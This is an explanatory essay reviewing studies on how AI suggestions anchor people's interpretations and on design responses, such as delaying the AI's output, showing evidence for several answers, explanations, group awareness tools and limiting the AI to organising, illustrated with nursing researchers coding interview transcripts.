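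Given 30 minutes, the late group scored the same as people without the AI, but their essays were less one-sided. Eight of the 48 had first written only arguments against the offer, then added about two in favour that had appeared in the chatbot's answers. So a delay can let people keep their own arguments and still use the AI to find ones they missed.

This is only a partial test of early interpretations. The chatbot only answered questions, so nobody had to read an unrequested account of the documents. The scoring also counted arguments from a fixed list and didn't measure whether a person's overall view of the dispute moved towards the AI's.

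In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions that people answer after seeing the AI's work, when delaying it can no longer help. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, including finding the main themes in app reviews. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error. Before giving a final verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind one of the plan's steps, some had to imagine a crucial step failing, and some had to do both. A control group just clicked "Proceed".

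People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who imagined a failure, but not reliably fewer than the control group. The abstract's claim that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance" therefore rests on a comparison with another prompt. In an analysis that adjusted for individual differences, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of assessing a draft correctly. But that analysis may have counted mistakes as successes, because it reverses the order of all four groups and makes faulty drafts appear easier to assess than sound ones, when the raw figures show the opposite. If so, the prompt did beat the control, but the results as reported can't settle the matter. An earlier prompt that asked detectives to evaluate their partner's notes failed in its larger experiment, which is another reason for caution.

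### When the user anchors the AI

One drawback of judging first is that people may reveal their conclusion when they ask for help, which gives the adviser an anchor. OBHDP (2024), a journal's newsletter, gives the example of someone who asks how long a project will take and adds, "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?"

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, found that people asking for numerical advice included an anchor between 20 and 50 per cent of the time. Larrick (2026), in *Including anchors when seeking advice*, puts the figure at about a third. People included an anchor more often when they wanted to seem capable, and doing so did improve the impression they made. They included one less often when they wanted to avoid influencing the adviser.

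The drawback is that when one person hears the other's opinion, the two opinions share some of the same error. Suppose 12 nurses blame workload, but Marek counts 8 and his colleague would have counted 14. Their average would be 11. If he tells her his count and she lowers hers to 12, her count is exactly right, but the average falls to 10, which is further from the true number.

In two more studies with 2,109 participants, Reif and colleagues found that people who had engaged more deeply with a decision were more likely to anchor their adviser. Advising people to think independently first can therefore make them less likely to get an independent second opinion.

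These studies were about advice between people. Everett and colleagues' trial with physicians showed that an AI can be anchored too. But that trial didn't vary how hard the physicians thought beforehand, so it doesn't show whether harder thinking makes people more likely to reveal their answer to an AI. The wish to impress should matter less with software, but a conclusion someone has just worked out will still be the first thing that comes to mind as they type.

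Instructions to work independently didn't protect the physicians' AI, so a more reliable design would have the AI record its interpretation before it receives the user's, and keep the AI's interpretation hidden until the user has finished. The nursing researchers could do this themselves by saving the AI's themes unread, or by asking for themes in a new conversation that doesn't mention their own.

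### Showing evidence for several answers

An AI can show evidence for and against several answers instead of recommending one. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, calls this evaluative AI. If an anchor works by drawing attention to evidence that fits it, seeing the evidence for other answers should weaken its effect, much as giving reasons against a price did for the car experts.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. For each feature of a house, such as its age, their software calculated a weight of evidence:

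weight of evidence = log (probability of the feature if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the feature if it is false)

Evidence with a positive weight supports the hypothesis, and evidence with a negative weight counts against it. If nurses mention exhaustion equally often whether they left because of workload or a hostile manager, the weight is 0, and the display would show that exhaustion favours neither explanation.

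| | AI's answer with its evidence | Evidence for the AI's answer, with the answer hidden | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time taken | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

When people saw evidence for all three prices instead of a plain recommendation, they agreed with wrong answers 21 percentage points less often but rejected right answers 7 points more often, and they took no longer. Whether this improves decisions overall depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment, it was wrong about half of the houses. Even if everyone who avoided a wrong answer had found the right one, a plain recommendation would produce more right answers once the AI was right more than about 76 per cent of the time.

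The display can also mislead users when its evidence supports the wrong answer. For one house, the evidence pointed to a medium price when the true price was high, and every participant chose medium.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports a less encouraging experiment, in which evidence for and against the options did not significantly improve decisions. People saw the evidence only if they asked for it, and they made little use of it. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically, which may explain the difference in results. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, warns that weighing evidence takes more effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

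*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes having several models with different sources and styles of reasoning debate the hypotheses. It is a position paper that offers a research agenda but no results.

An AI's list of themes may leave out the best one, a problem the house-price experiment avoided because a price has to be low, medium or high. It would be safer for Ines to type in her own theme and have the AI find passages for and against it. She might still favour her theme, but the AI wouldn't have chosen it for her.

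### Explaining the answer

Explanations of an AI's advice are supposed to help people notice when it is wrong. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having people judge whether job applicants met a list of criteria. Each person assessed 16 CVs, and a quarter of the AI's advice was wrong. In two experiments, some participants saw the words that had supposedly mattered most to the AI highlighted in the CV. In a third, some saw a bar for each criterion, green if the applicant fully met it and red if not.

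None of these explanations reliably helped people reject wrong advice, even when they had unlimited time. In the experiment with bars, people judged 72 per cent of applicants correctly without advice, 77 per cent with correct advice and 63 per cent with wrong advice. The bars made people who received wrong advice more confident (about 5.3 out of 7, compared with 5.0 without the bars) but no more accurate.

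Selective accessibility offers a reason, since the explanations gave people more evidence for one answer and none about the alternatives.

The resource-rational model implies that explanations should help if they make checking easy enough. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* similarly argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary of five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. Cecil and colleagues had expected their bars to make checking easy, because all-green bars for an applicant the AI calls unsuitable are an obvious contradiction. Easy checking may therefore be necessary for explanations to reduce over-reliance, but not sufficient.

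If an AI links each theme to passages in the transcripts, the researchers can quickly confirm that nurses did complain about rigid shifts. But they would still have to read the transcripts to discover that the list omits distrust of managers.

### Showing a group where it disagrees

Group awareness tools show members how their knowledge, attention or views differ, and leave them to decide what to do about it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Guidance Towards Addressing Over-Reliance on AI in Sensemaking*, propose adding AI to these tools. Their example is a chart of how well members think they understand each topic. An AI analyses the group's discussions and shades a topic lightly if the discussions don't match what members reported. Members can hover over the topic to see the quotations behind the AI's assessment. Zhao and colleagues hope that a visible discrepancy will start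 a discussion, whereas direct instructions would encourage the group to follow them. Their proposal draws on a literature search, and they report no test with users.

Experiments with human groups give it some indirect support. In Convertino and colleagues' study, mixed teams corrected their early bias. In Goyal and Fussell's study, a design that included a display of suspects helped pairs find the killer.

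But Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people read less carefully once they know what their colleagues prefer. A tool for the nursing researchers could therefore show from the start who has read which transcripts, but should hide their themes until all three have recorded some. If they have all seen the AI's list first, the tool may show mostly agreement. The AI's shading is also an early interpretation of the group itself.

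An AI could also play devil's advocate against whichever reading the group favours. This is one of the few options left after a whole team has seen the same list. It should help for the same reason as considering the opposite, but the car experts came up with their own objections, so their results support it only indirectly. An AI told to object will object to good readings as well as bad ones, and if it is as persuasive as recent experiments suggest, it could talk a group out of a sound conclusion. Members who know it was told to object may also stop listening. Arguing against one reading, such as "workload", also won't necessarily lead anyone to think of another, such as distrust of managers.

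### Limiting the AI to organising

The last option is to let the AI organise the material and leave the interpretation to people. Akhtar (2026) recommends this for designers in *Between Algorithm (AI) and Intuition (Human)*. The recommendation is based on a comparison between a designer's reading of 20 students' comments on video-conferencing software and an analysis by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The AI counted well and picked out a suggestion about voice typing that only one student had made. But when a student wrote that teachers "do not encourage separate group discussions", the AI recorded this as a request to make the software's breakout rooms more prominent. Akhtar read the comment as a criticism of the teaching.

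Akhtar would therefore have the AI do the initial coding, counting and quotation extraction, and leave designers to set priorities, weigh contradictions and notice what nobody mentioned. *Not a Collaborator or a Supervisor, but an Assistant* (2025), an interview study with 16 qualitative researchers, divides the work similarly, with the AI suggesting short codes for passages and researchers developing the themes.

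The breakout-room example shows why that dividing line fails. The AI misread the comment while labelling it, which is part of the work Akhtar would give it. In experiments by Choi and colleagues and by Schroeder and colleagues, suggested labels alone shifted people's readings considerably. Researchers can correct such errors, as the coders in *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* did, but only by doing the careful checking that the AI was supposed to spare them.

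A stricter division would let the AI search, count and fetch quotations only for themes the researchers have already named. The AI would then have much less chance to anchor them, but they would have to do the early reading themselves and would miss any good theme that only the AI would have found. Akhtar compared two readings of one small set of comments, which can't show whether either division protects users from the AI's influence.

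### Which design suits which task?

No study has tested any of these designs in a case like the nurses', where people choose themes freely, and measured how far they moved towards the AI's themes. The right-hand column gives the closest evidence for each design.

| Task | Design | Main cost | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a few dozen interviews | Everyone records themes before seeing the AI's | Hours of reading | Open-ended essays, scored by counting arguments |
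| Choosing among known options, such as diagnoses | Evidence for and against each option | People reject more good advice | Scored answers only |
| Diagnosing an urgent fault | AI first, with evidence for rival causes | Some anchoring | Essays with a 10-minute limit; scored answers |
| Interpreting more documents than anyone can read | People read a sample first, then the AI searches the rest for their themes | Themes that are absent from the sample | A comparison of two readings |
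| Planning a trip | Everyone states preferences before the AI suggests anything | A few minutes | None of these tests |

An urgent fault is the clearest case for letting the AI suggest causes first. An engineer whose system is failing has too little time to form a careful view and can often test a suspected cause within minutes. Once the system is running again, an engineer who hasn't seen the AI's hypotheses would be a good person to start the separate investigation into why it failed.

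Twenty transcripts are few enough to read, so the nursing researchers could have recorded their own themes before seeing the list. Now that all three have seen it, they can't recover an independent reading by being more careful. They could still give the transcripts to a fourth researcher without mentioning the five themes.
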